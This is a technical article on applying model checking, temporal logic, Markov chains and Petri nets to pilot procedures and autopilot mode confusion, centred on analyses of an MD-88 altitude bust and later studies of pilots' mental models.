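# Formal verification and Markov models of pilot and operator procedures

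## Crew procedures, model checking and Markov chains

Formal verification proves mathematically whether a model of a system has a stated property. A Markov model describes a system as a set of states, with a probability or a rate per unit of time for each move between them. Formal verification has had its clearest successes with computer hardware, and engineers have long used Markov models to estimate how often components fail and how long jobs wait in a queue. Both methods also apply to people's work if an analyst can write it down as steps. Airline pilots, air traffic controllers, drone operators and customers at a bank machine all follow procedures while automation changes state around them, and accidents often come from a combination of human step and machine state that nobody foresaw. Formal verification searches every combination the model allows, and a Markov model adds how probable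 each one is or how soon it is likely to occur.

### Two pilots, a checklist and an autopilot

The usual definitions for airline work come from the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to airlines, *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017). It defines a procedure as a series of actions and decisions in a set order that leads to a stated goal. Of the two pilots, the pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, and the pilot monitoring watches the path and the systems, calls out deviations and steps in if necessary. They can swap roles in flight, with a spoken handover.

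In normal operations, a checklist mostly confirms work that the crew has already done. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures*, a NASA report by Barshi, Mauro and colleagues (2016), describes how pilots usually configure the aircraft from memory, in a practised sequence called a flow, and then run a short checklist to verify selected items. One pilot reads an item, and the other looks at the control and answers with its actual setting. Crews rarely meet emergencies outside training, so in an emergency they use the checklist as a do-list, reading each line and carrying it out before reading the next.

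A radio call from a controller can interrupt any of this. The FAA lists errors that tend to follow, including leaving a step undone after an interruption and seeing the expected setting instead of the real one. It advises crews that lose their place to restart that section of the checklist. Interruptions also affect where a check can go in the procedure. The wing flaps need hydraulic pressure, which many aircraft have only after engine start, so the natural time to set and check them for takeoff is during the taxi to the runway. But Barshi and colleagues point out that both pilots then need to look outside for signs and other traffic, and the controller may call with new instructions.

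An autopilot's behaviour depends on its mode. In vertical speed mode it holds a chosen rate of climb, and in flight level change mode it holds a chosen airspeed. If the altitude capture function is armed, meaning ready to engage by itself, the autopilot should level the aircraft off at the selected altitude. If capture is not armed, the aircraft keeps climbing, as once happened on an MD-88 airliner. The flight mode annunciator, a strip of text on the instrument panel, displays the current modes, and good practice is to read it after every change. Mode confusion arises when the automation is in a different mode from the one the operator believes it is in. It is a common cause of automation surprises, in which the automation does something the operator did not expect.

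Airlines test new procedures in simulators. Barshi and colleagues recommend that the developers fly a procedure first, under varied weather, radio calls and calls from the cabin, and that ordinary line pilots with only the standard training then do the same. In one carefully evaluated case, procedures from the wider design process that includes this testing cut the errors that observers counted by 84 percent. But a test programme can stage only a small number of situations. A ten-item checklist has 2^10 × 3^10 × 5, or about 302 million, different runs if a radio call may or may not arrive before each item, the crew may do each item correctly, wrongly or not at all, and the autopilot may start in any of five modes. At ten minutes each, these runs would take more than 5,700 years in a simulator. Nearly all of them would be harmless, and many would differ in ways that do not matter, but nobody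 can tell beforehand which runs need testing.

### State machines and model checking

A model checker is a program that checks all the cases in such a set. It needs the system described as a state machine, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and rules for how one combination of values can follow another. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013), a review of the field, gives the example of a light and two switches. Each switch is up or down, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. The three variables have eight combinations of values, but if the light responds instantly to the switches, only four can occur. Each flip of a switch moves the machine from one of these four to another.

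A model of a cockpit procedure has the same structure with more variables, such as the current checklist item, the autopilot mode, the altitude band and whether the controller has called. The human part is often a task model, which formally describes the steps a person takes to do a job, their order and their conditions. It is usually a tree that breaks large activities into smaller ones and finally into single actions. In the simplest form of model checking, a program starts at the initial state, generates every state that can come next, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. Along the way it tests the analyst's property. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens in any reachable state. If the property fails, the program returns a counterexample, the sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

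One of the examples in the review is a car with cruise control on a road where traffic merges halfway along and a traffic light stands at the end. The task model lets the driver keep to a desired speed, avoid merging cars by speeding up or slowing down, and respond to the light. The property was that the car is never at the intersection, on red, without having stopped. It failed, and the counterexample ran as follows:

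1. The driver reaches the desired speed and switches on the cruise control.
2. A car merges. The driver accelerates to get ahead of it and stays at the higher speed.
3. The light turns red, and the driver takes the foot off the accelerator.
4. The car slows to the cruise speed, holds it, and enters the intersection.

The problem comes from the order of the steps and a cruise setting the driver made some time earlier, not from a serious mistake in any single step.

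The search cannot establish whether a real driver would fail to brake at step 4. The same limit applies to every result of this kind, because a proof covers only the model and its usefulness depends on the model's validity. If the model leaves out something that matters, the analysis can miss a real problem. For example, a model in which the pilot always reads the mode annunciator will never reveal what happens when the pilot does not. If the model permits something that never occurs, the analysis can report a problem that does not exist. Bolton and colleagues therefore treat a violated property as a lead for a usability expert or an experiment to follow up.

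The other standing difficulty is the size of the models. Each additional two-valued variable can double the number of states, so twenty of them allow about a million states and thirty allow more than a billion. This growth is called state explosion. Techniques for reducing it include compact symbolic encodings of whole sets of states, merging symmetrical cases, and abstraction, which drops detail that the property does not depend on. These techniques can help a great deal when a system is regular enough. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, cite an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than ten billion states. Continuous quantities are harder to handle. A 2013 review by Bolton and colleagues put the limit for mixed discrete and continuous models at about half a dozen continuous variables, which is few for an aircraft in motion. Analysts therefore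 often divide altitude into bands such as below, at and above the target, and accept the loss of detail. The alternative is theorem proving, in which an analyst directs a proof program. It does not have the same limit on size, but at the time of the review it required much expert labour and was less likely to reveal behaviour that the analyst had not thought of.

Formal analyses vary in how much of the human they model, and some leave the human out entirely. One study of an infusion pump, which feeds medicine into a vein, checked whether the top line of the display showed one of three delivery messages exactly when the pump was delivering. The check failed because a function key could replace the line with a different message while the medicine was still flowing. This could lead to mode confusion, but it doesn't prove that any nurse would be confused. To look for the confusion itself, an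 analyst can represent the operator's mental model, their working idea of how the automation behaves, as a second state machine. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, used a model checker to find the scenarios in which the two machines diverge. The weak point of this method is the second machine. As Bolton and colleagues note, the psychologist Donald Norman described real mental models as incomplete, unstable and hard for people to run, and extracting one from a pilot is difficult.

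### Recovery that can happen and recovery that must

Operators make errors but correct most of them, so analysts study recovery as well as error. A recovery path is a sequence of states that leads from an error to safe operation. Temporal logic uses four letters to distinguish what can happen on such paths from what must happen. A means "on every path from here" and E means "on at least one path from here". G means "at every state along the path" and F means "at some state along the path, now or later". The letters combine in pairs, so AG means "in every state that the system can reach".

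AG(error implies EF safe) therefore means that at least one path leads to safety from every reachable error state. AG(error implies AF safe) means that every path from every reachable error state eventually reaches safety. Both can be paraphrased in English as "the crew can always recover" or "the system always recovers", so they are easy to confuse. A model with one error state, one safe state and one crash state illustrates the difference, where the crash state cannot be left and is not labelled "error".

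| Moves available in the error state | AG(error implies EF safe) | AG(error implies AF safe) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the error | True | True |
| Correct the error, or carry on without noticing | True | False |
| Correct the error, or crash | True | False |
| Carry on without noticing, or crash | False | False |

In the third row, a system that can crash straight from an error state still passes the EF test, because one good branch is enough. The second row's failure of the AF test is less alarming, because the counterexample is an operator who never notices the error. An analyst may rule this out by assuming that the operator eventually acts. The proof then succeeds, but it depends on that assumption, and the operator may act only after the fuel has run out.

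Published work contains the same ambiguity. In a syringe pump study described by Bolton and colleagues, José Campos and Michael Harrison checked a formula of the form AG(X implies EF Y) for each of the 2,862 ordered pairs of the pump's 54 interface states. Every check came out true, so a nurse can get from any state of the interface to any other by some sequence of actions. Bolton and colleagues paraphrase the formula as "there is some future state when the interface will be in state Y". A reader could easily take that to mean that the interface is certain to reach Y, which is the AF claim and was not established by the checks.

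### From the Nagoya crash to two surveys

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people, and conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot contributed to the accident. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) opened with the crash and warned that the problem was not confined to one aircraft type, manufacturer, airline or region. Psychologists were already studying it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in a report to NASA on pilots and cockpit computers, had a chapter titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" Computer scientists had taken up the problem by 1999, when Rushby first presented the comparison of machine and mental model. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013) reviewed the scattered work on interfaces, mental models and tasks. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine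 Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) also covered simulation models, with aviation in mind. Only one of the twelve entries in its table of formal models could handle probability. Wang and Pinto found good support for chance and time among simulation models, but those models do not cover every case.

### Markov chains, with a worked example

The simplest probabilistic model is the discrete-time Markov chain. It moves in steps, and the current state determines the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the system got there. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1.

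Suppose a pilot has to set a value, such as the altitude at which the autopilot should level off, and sets it correctly with probability 0.95. A check then catches a wrong value with probability 0.9 and sends the pilot back to set it again. The probabilities of failure at these two steps, 0.05 and 0.1, are human error probabilities, which are estimates of the chance that a person fails at a given step under given conditions. What is the chance that the procedure ends with an unnoticed wrong value?

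Four states are enough: *set*, where the pilot is about to enter the value; *wrong*, where a wrong value awaits the check; *finished right*; and *finished wrong*. From *set* the chain goes to *finished right* with probability 0.95 and to *wrong* with probability 0.05. From *wrong* it returns to *set* with probability 0.9 and goes to *finished wrong* with probability 0.1. Call the unknown chance x. On the first pass the procedure ends badly with probability 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. With probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 the pilot is back at the start, and from there the chance of a bad end is x again, since the chain keeps no record of the first attempt. Hence

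x = 0.005 + 0.045x, so x = 0.005 / 0.955 ≈ 0.0052.

The procedure ends with a wrong value about 0.52 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent without a check. The pilot sets the value 1 / 0.955, or about 1.05, times on average.

This result assumes that the check raises no false alarms and that a redo is as reliable as the first attempt. Neither assumption matters much here. If the check wrongly rejected 2 percent of correct values, the chance of a bad end would rise to 0.53 percent, and the main effect would be extra work. If each redo were correct only 80 percent of the time, perhaps because the pilot was by then flustered, the chance would rise to 0.61 percent. The quality of the check matters far more, since a check that caught only half of the errors would leave a 2.6 percent chance. The model also assumes that the check is equally likely to catch every error, which is doubtful when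 both pilots have heard the same radio message. If one error in five came from a shared mishearing that no cross-check could catch, the chance of a bad end would be 0.014 / 0.964, or about 1.5 percent, nearly three times the first figure.

In the same four-state model, *wrong* is the error and *finished right* is the safe state. AG(error implies EF safe) holds because the check may catch the mistake, but AG(error implies AF safe) fails, with a counterexample in which the check misses it. The Markov chain also gives the probability of recovery: from *wrong*, the crew ends with the right value about 89.5 percent of the time.

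Crews also make choices, and there may be no sensible way to assign them probabilities. A Markov decision process can include these choices without doing so. In each state, one or more actions are available, and each action has its own probabilities for what happens next. A policy is a rule that picks an action wherever there is a choice. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines a discrete-time Markov chain as the special case with one choice per state. If the pilot in the example can skip the check at will, the probability of an unnoticed error is 5 percent under the worst policy and 0.52 percent under the best. An ordinary model checker reports whether an outcome can happen, while a probabilistic one such as Storm automatically computes the outcome's probability, or its maximum or minimum over all policies, by solving a system of equations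 much like the one for x above.

### Waiting times and races

Steps in a discrete-time Markov chain have no duration, but in a cockpit the outcome often depends on how long things take. A continuous-time Markov chain gives each transition a rate, the constant chance per unit of time that it occurs. If a period t is divided into n short slices, the chance that a transition with rate r does not occur in a given slice is about 1 − rt/n. The chance that it does not occur in any of them is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−rt) as the slices shrink. The chance that the transition has occurred by time t is therefore 1 − exp(−rt). This is the exponential distribution, and the average wait is 1/r. For example, a pilot who takes ten seconds on average to notice a wrong mode has a rate of 0.1 per second. In this model, the probability that the pilot has noticed is 0.63 within ten seconds and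 0.95 within thirty.

Two transitions often compete. If the pilot notices at rate a and the aircraft leaves its assigned altitude at rate b, the chances of the two events are always in the ratio a to b, so the pilot notices first with probability a/(a+b). If the pilot takes ten seconds on average to notice and the aircraft takes forty seconds on average to leave its altitude, a is 0.1 per second and b is 0.025, and the pilot notices first with probability 0.1/0.125, or 80 percent.

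The 20 percent failure rate depends heavily on the assumption of constant rates. An aircraft in a steady climb reaches its altitude at a predictable time. If it leaves the altitude after exactly forty seconds, instead of after a random time with an average of forty, the pilot notices in time with probability 1 − exp(−4), about 98 percent. The failure rate then falls from 20 percent to under 2, with no change in either average. The pilot's constant rate is also open to question. A constant rate is memoryless, so a pilot who has looked at the display for nine seconds without seeing the problem is as likely to see it in the next second as at the start. In contrast, the distribution of measured human response times usually rises to a peak some time after the prompt and then tails off.

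## An MD-88 climbs through its assigned altitude

In 1995, NASA researcher Everett Palmer reported a case in which a simulated MD-88 climbed through its assigned altitude. It was one of five altitude deviations in a study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Nothing in the simulated aircraft had failed, and the decisive events took only a few seconds, so the case was well suited to trying out formal methods on a cockpit. Four papers analysed it between 1997 and 2002.

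### From 2,100 to 5,500 feet

Rushby retells the incident in detail. The crew had broken off an approach to land and levelled off at 2,100 feet when the controller cleared them to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain dialled 5,000 into the altitude window, which armed the capture function, and selected vertical speed mode at about 2,000 feet per minute. The crew retracted the flaps and then the slats on the way up. The rest went as follows:

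1. Passing 4,000 feet, the captain presses the airspeed button. The autopilot changes from vertical speed mode to airspeed mode, and the capture function stays armed.
2. Three seconds later the aircraft is close enough to 5,000 feet to begin levelling off. The autopilot switches by itself to a mode called altitude capture, which flies the level-off curve, and this switch disarms the capture function. On the mode annunciator the letters ALT vanish from the window for armed modes, and ALT CAP appears in the window for the current mode.
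3. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turns the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The autopilot leaves altitude capture mode and returns to vertical speed mode.
4. The aircraft passes 5,000 feet, still climbing at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain says "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," presses the altitude hold button and switches off the automatic throttle.
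5. The aircraft levels off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning repeats the word "altitude".

Four seconds earlier, the same turn of the wheel would have changed only the rate of climb, because the capture function was still armed and would have leveled the aircraft off at 5,000 feet. Once the autopilot had entered altitude capture mode, the turn removed that limit. Palmer called the case a "kill-the-capture" bust, using pilots' slang for flying through an assigned altitude. The captain's explanation was wrong, because the function had armed as it should and then disarmed itself.

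A tenth of a second is too short to read a display and react to it, so the captain must have begun the movement before the mode changed. *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, a one-page teaching slide, describes the same sequence. In it, the pilot wanted a less abrupt level-off, looked at the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the annunciator, and was reaching for the wheel when the autopilot switched modes. That motive is hard to reconcile with a setting of 4,000 feet per minute, unless the aircraft was climbing even faster at that moment. After the switch, the aircraft had about 900 feet left to climb, which takes 13 or 14 seconds at that rate. During that time, the only sign of the missing limit was a blank window.

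### Three variables and an invariant

Rushby's model of the autopilot has two variables. One is the pitch mode, which can be vertical speed, airspeed, altitude capture or altitude hold, and the other is whether the capture function is armed. The model leaves out altitudes, speeds and dial settings because the surprise involves only changes between modes.

A third variable represents the pilot by recording whether capture is in force according to a simple mental model that Rushby assumed. In this model, the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, and the capture function determines whether the climb has a limit. Once armed, the function stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. The mental model leaves out altitude capture mode. This omission is not an error in itself, since a pilot may know about the mode and regard it as the autopilot's way of carrying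 out the capture.

In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) use a generic mental model rather than a real pilot's, because a comparison with one pilot's beliefs would reveal something about that pilot, whereas the analyst wants to know whether the design invites confusion. They suggest deriving the generic model from training manuals or from a plain requirement, such as that a button should act as a toggle.

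Six rules change the three variables:

| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the pilot's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects vertical speed | Pitch mode becomes vertical speed | None |
| Pilot selects airspeed | Pitch mode becomes airspeed | None |
| Pilot selects altitude hold | Pitch mode becomes altitude hold | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Armed becomes not armed, or the reverse | In force becomes not in force, or the reverse |
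| Aircraft comes near the altitude | If armed, pitch mode becomes altitude capture and the function disarms | None |
| Aircraft arrives at the altitude | If armed or in altitude capture, pitch mode becomes altitude hold and the function disarms | Capture is no longer in force |

Any rule can fire at any time, so the model allows sequences that no aircraft could fly, such as reaching an altitude before coming near it. Rushby allowed these sequences deliberately. If the model has no bad state with them included, a stricter model has none either. The analyst needs to add physical detail only when an impossible sequence produces a false alarm.

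The property to check is an invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. The real autopilot is set to stop at the altitude if the function is armed or if the pitch mode is already altitude capture. The invariant therefore requires that

pilot believes capture is in force = (function is armed OR pitch mode is altitude capture).

Rushby compared the pilot's beliefs about the modes with the actual modes, so he did not have to model how an aircraft climbs. He would have needed such a model to check the more obvious property that an armed capture eventually leads to level flight at the chosen altitude.

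### Three surprises, one after another

Rushby ran the model in Murphi, a model checker from Stanford University, which found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz PC:

| Event | Pitch mode | Function armed | Pilot believes capture in force | Invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Holds |
| Pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Holds |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | Altitude capture | No | Yes | Holds |
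| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | Fails |

This is the simulator incident without the captain's press of the airspeed button in between. Rushby, Crow and Palmer explain it by merging the real autopilot's "armed" and "altitude capture" states, because the pilot's model has only one state for both. From the merged state, selecting vertical speed sometimes keeps the capture and sometimes cancels it, and a pilot who does not distinguish the two states cannot tell which will happen.

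*Murphi busts an altitude* (Palmer, 1999) describes another Murphi model of the same case, with rules for both the pilot and the autopilot. The check failed on the same sequence of human and machine events that the simulator had recorded. Palmer already knew that sequence, so the result shows that the model could reproduce it, but is weaker evidence that an analyst would have found it in advance.

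Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had already analysed the autopilot logic by hand and proposed a repair, which was to keep the capture function armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. In Rushby's terms, entering altitude hold now disarms the function, and coming near the altitude no longer does.

With those changes, Murphi found a new violation after two events. The pilot arms the function and then selects altitude hold, perhaps to pause the climb. The repaired autopilot disarms the function, but the pilot still expects it to be armed when the climb resumes. Rushby found the same problem in Leveson and Palmer's own specification. They had not reported it in their manual analysis, although they had warned that the repair might conflict with other goals of the design. Rushby did not know what a real MD-88 does here, and chose to let altitude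 hold suspend the function without disarming it.

The next run produced a third violation. The pilot arms the function, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. The function disarms, but the pitch mode is still altitude capture, so the aircraft keeps levelling off while the pilot expects it to climb without limit. This finding depends on Rushby's assumption that the button is a toggle. In the incident, the captain armed the function by setting an altitude, and Leveson and Palmer's specification has a button that the pilot pushes in or pulls out.

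Rushby's fix made the autopilot ignore the capture button in altitude capture mode. Murphi then found no errors after exploring 7 states and firing 41 rules in 0.23 seconds. Vertical speed, airspeed and altitude hold can each occur with the capture function armed or not armed, which gives six states. Altitude capture occurs only with the function armed, which adds a seventh. Each of the six rules can fire in all seven states, except that the capture button does nothing in altitude capture mode, so there are 6 × 7 − 1 = 41 firings.

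Rushby's last fix also changed the model of the pilot, because it blocked the whole rule for the capture button, including the part that updates the pilot's belief. The pilot in the final model therefore knows that a press has no effect during altitude capture mode, although the original mental model did not include that mode. If only the autopilot ignored the press, the pilot would believe that the capture was off while it was still on, and the invariant would fail again. The agreement between pilot and autopilot thus depends on a display or training course that teaches pilots that the button has no effect in that mode.

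Leveson and Palmer also foresaw a problem that would not show up in a model without altitudes. If the function stays armed and the pilot selects vertical speed near the target altitude, the aircraft is still near it a moment later, so the autopilot can switch straight back to altitude capture. They suggested that the logic might need a delay or margin to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

### A pilot who forgets

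The model so far assumes that the pilot's memory is perfect. To relax this assumption, Rushby added a rule named "whoops", which can flip the pilot's belief about the capture at any moment. Murphi immediately found many violations.

Rushby then added a light that is on exactly when the function is armed, and had the pilot look at it before every action and correct the belief to match. The invariant still failed between a lapse and the next look, so Rushby replaced it with a weaker check that the pilot's belief matches the autopilot's state immediately after each pilot action. Murphi found no violations. Rushby concluded that the final design held no surprises for a forgetful pilot who follows the light, or for a pilot who never forgets, with or without the light.

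The weaker check does not cover a pilot who does nothing. If the pilot wrongly remembers arming the function and only watches the climb, the aircraft flies through its assigned altitude and the check never applies. The captain in the simulator thought something like this had happened. Rushby had also tried checking that the autopilot is in altitude hold whenever the pilot believes a capture has just ended. That check passed only when the pilot never misremembered.

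The habit of looking before acting is also more reliable in the model than in a cockpit, because the model treats looking and acting as a single step, so nothing can happen between them. The MD-88 already had an equivalent of the light, the letters ALT in the annunciator's window for armed modes, but they disappeared a tenth of a second before the captain turned the wheel. If the light and the habit are added to the unrepaired logic, the recorded sequence passes the check, because the modeled pilot sees that the light is off, concludes that the climb has no limit and turns the wheel knowingly. Leveson and Palmer's repair protects a pilot whose hand is already moving, because coming near the altitude no longer disarms anything.

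### Searching without a model of the pilot

Leveson and Palmer had found the original problem without a mental model. Nancy Leveson and her colleagues kept a list of design features that tend to cause mode errors, with about 15 entries by the time of Rushby's paper. One entry is the indirect mode change, in which the automation changes mode without operator action. Leveson and Palmer wrote a formal specification of the relevant part of the MD-88 autopilot, searched it for such features, and found the automatic switch into altitude capture mode and its effect on the capture function. The specification was designed for people to read and also served as the software requirements, so the analysis required no separate model. However, a reader can miss things, as happened with the altitude hold problem even in this tiny example.

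In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion* (1998), Butler, Miller and colleagues tried to automate the search with PVS, a theorem prover. They modeled a flight guidance system, which selects modes and computes steering commands, as a simplified composite of several real business-jet systems. They then tried to prove properties they expected to be false, such as "no mode ever changes without crew input". The proof got stuck on exactly the cases where the property fails, which gave them a list of indirect mode changes. One occurred when the aircraft exceeded its speed limit while the flight director, which displays steering cues, was off. The system turned the flight director on and selected two default modes.

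Lüttgen and Carreno (1999), in *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking*, repeated the analysis of this guidance system with Murphi and two other model checkers. The model had 242 states with 14 possible events in each, for a total of 3,388 transitions, and each tool searched them all in under two seconds. Lüttgen and Carreno found the error traces easier to interpret than the failed proofs. They also found that one condition in the earlier PVS work was too broad and wrongly marked some situations as sources of confusion.

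Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003), in *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, applied both a model checker and the theorem prover PVS to a later specification. The model checker was mostly quicker to use but returned one counterexample at a time, while PVS listed all the open cases together. Their best example concerns roll mode, a default that takes over when another mode ends. People who knew the specification well had listed nineteen ways into it. The analysis found two more and corrected several of the nineteen, though none of the 21 was surprising in retrospect.

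These searches produce lists of suspicious behaviour, and a person has to decide which entries matter, because many indirect mode changes are intentional and harmless. Altitude capture is one example, and a pilot who leaves the controls alone wants it to happen. Rushby's method flags a mode change only if it breaks an expectation that a pilot might plausibly have. He regarded the two approaches as complementary.

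Rushby used the model to explain the method and said that it might not match the real DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot. The analysis was meant to find possible surprises, not to prove that there are none. The method also leaves out most of human cognition, including the difficulty of recalling the right mental model and the effect of too many demands on attention. A model that covers only the changes between modes can show that a switch happens but not why it is dangerous. Butler and colleagues cite the crash of an Airbus A330 on a test flight at Toulouse in June 1994, where the autopilot unexpectedly entered its altitude acquisition mode, which lacked the pitch limit that the other modes had.

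### What pilots know about their autopilots

Rushby's method requires pilots to have mental models definite enough to write down. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested what pilots know by asking 202 airline pilots to explain events in which automation that was working correctly did something unexpected. Of the questionnaires, 178 were usable. Each pilot received the takeoff question and two of the other four, and could give any number of explanations.

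| Event | Main reason | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft overshoots the radio beam to the runway | The turn towards the beam was too sharp | 83% |
| Aircraft ignores a newly set lower altitude and keeps climbing | The autopilot was already in altitude capture mode | 49% |
| Aircraft does not turn straight after takeoff | The autopilot holds its track up to a certain height | 48% |
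| Aircraft does not join the approach to a new runway | The change left a gap in the stored route | 29% |
| Aircraft misses a height restriction on the descent | The flight computer's calculation is hidden from the pilot | 21% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 19 to 86 percent, but those figures match the pilot counts in the results table, and the percentages run from 21 to 83. Explanations were best for the runway beam, where a pilot flying by hand faces the same problem as the autopilot, and worst for the two events that depend on the flight management computer.

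The altitude question resembles the MD-88 case. About half of the pilots explained it acceptably, 42 percent gave no acceptable explanation, and 9 percent gave a mixture. Neither rank, flight hours nor the source of a pilot's automation training predicted the quality of the explanations, although the captains averaged 10,854 flight hours and the first officers 2,418.

A mental model that omits altitude capture mode therefore seems to describe many airline pilots fairly well, which supports Rushby's choice. But the survey does not show that one generic model can represent all pilots, and since experience made no difference, modelling an experienced pilot would not solve the problem. The analyst would have to run the check with several mental models, which is practical when each run takes a quarter of a second. The survey also cannot separate pilots with a definite but wrong model from those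 with no model at all, because Mauro and colleagues counted both blank and implausible answers as wrong. Some pilots were also answering about aircraft they did not fly, and explaining an event on paper differs from predicting it in the air.

Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, objected to Rushby's approach because it depends on assumptions about what pilots believe. They assumed instead that the pilot knows the autopilot's logic perfectly and can err only by missing a change of state. A Petri net is a diagram of places and transitions in which tokens mark the current state, and a transition can fire only when every place leading into it holds a token. The paper uses one token for the autopilot's actual state and another for the state the pilot has reason to believe in. A transition that the pilot triggers or notices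 moves both tokens, while an automatic change that the pilot misses moves only the autopilot's. Any transition that still needs both tokens in the old place is then dead, meaning that it can never fire. An analyst can therefore search a net for dead transitions without first listing every way the pilot's belief might differ from the autopilot's actual state.

They designed an autopilot of their own, based on several modern ones, and found three automatic changes that led to dead transitions:

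- If the aircraft is levelling off within 5 knots of its maximum speed, the autopilot climbs at 1,000 feet per minute to slow it down.
- If the aircraft exceeds its maximum speed, the autopilot disconnects, and the overspeed alarm suppresses the disconnection alarm.
- If the aircraft is descending within 5 knots of its maximum speed, the autopilot should climb, but since the selected altitude lies below, it levels off.

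Ten general aviation pilots then encountered these situations in a moving-base simulator. They knew the purpose of the experiment. They had received a tutorial on the logic and an hour of training, in which they experienced, explained and recovered from all three situations.

| Automatic change | Pilots who met it | Noticed it | Handled it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb instead of level-off | 9 | 2 | 1 |
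| Disconnection after overspeed | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Level-off instead of descent | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The climb risked a collision, because the controller had asked the pilots to level off to avoid another aircraft 600 feet above. All eight who climbed too far said they had noticed neither the mode change nor the altitude, so the number who noticed may be one instead of two. They had been busy entering the controller's instructions into the autopilot panel. The disconnection came at a quieter moment just below a target altitude, when the pilots were already watching the altimeter. They still took between 3 and 37 seconds to make the first useful action, although one press of the autopilot button would have been enough. In the descent, only one pilot reported understanding what had happened, and the others thought the autopilot had failed.

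These pilots had just learned the logic, so a poor mental model does not easily explain why they missed the climb. A pilot can get into the same trouble by missing an event or by misunderstanding a rule, and the captain's remark in the MD-88 simulator fits either explanation. The Petri net also still relies on an assumption about the pilot, because Pizziol and colleagues had to decide which changes a pilot would miss. They judged that the climb would go unnoticed because it was poorly displayed.

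The experiment was small, used light-aircraft pilots, and always presented the three situations in the same order. It included no automatic change that the net had classified as harmless, so it cannot show how well the net separates dangerous changes from safe ones. The net also gave all three changes the same status, although the pilots coped with one far better than with the other two. Pizziol and colleagues do not claim that their method finds every conflict.

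Designers cannot always fix the problem by changing the logic the way Leveson and Palmer did. Pizziol and colleagues note that every existing autopilot disconnects after an overspeed, because no control law can fly an aircraft outside its limits. The remaining options are training and the display. The pilots in their study had trained on all three situations shortly before the test. For the unexplained level-off, Pizziol and colleagues proposed the message "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent". Such a message helps only if the display shows what the pilot needs to predict the next mode, and on some autopilots it does not.

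## What an autopilot display must tell the pilot

On the autopilot of one widely used airliner, whether the aircraft levels off can depend on an altitude that no display shows. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, worked out this autopilot's logic in a long series of simulator flights, with help from an unnamed manufacturer. The pilot sets a target altitude on a dial and chooses a mode with one of three buttons. Hold Altitude keeps the present altitude. Change Level takes the aircraft to the target from above or below and levels off there. Vertical Speed climbs or descends at the rate set on a thumbwheel, and it levels off at the target only if the target is above the aircraft in a climb or below it in a descent. Otherwise, the aircraft keeps climbing or descending without limit.

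Near the target altitude, the autopilot switches by itself to Capture mode, as the MD-88's does. It switches when the remaining distance equals v²/2a, where v is the rate of climb or descent and a is the acceleration it uses to level off. An aircraft that climbs twice as fast therefore starts its capture four times as far from the target. With an acceleration of a twentieth of g, the capture would start about 350 feet below the target at 2,000 feet per minute and about 1,400 feet below it at 4,000.

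### One turn of the dial, four outcomes

A controller can change an aircraft's clearance at any time, so a pilot sometimes has to turn the altitude dial during a capture. Rushby (2001), in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, gives an example in round numbers. An aircraft is climbing in Vertical Speed mode at 2,000 feet per minute towards 27,000 feet, and the autopilot switches to Capture at 25,000. (So long a level-off would take an acceleration of less than a hundredth of g, but the wide gap keeps the cases apart.) As the aircraft passes 26,000 feet, the pilot selects a new altitude:

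1. **27,500 feet.** The aircraft keeps climbing and levels off at 27,500.
2. **26,500 feet.** The aircraft keeps climbing and levels off at 26,500, which is below the old target but still ahead.
3. **25,500 feet.** The aircraft stops climbing, descends to 25,500 and levels off.
4. **24,500 feet.** The aircraft climbs without limit.

In the last two cases the pilot asks for an altitude below the aircraft, but only one request produces a descent. This is because the autopilot compares the new target with the altitude at which it entered Capture mode, called the capture-start altitude, instead of with the aircraft's current altitude. Here the capture-start altitude is 25,000 feet, so 25,500 feet is ahead of it and 24,500 feet is behind. When the new target is behind, the autopilot returns to Vertical Speed mode with no limit.

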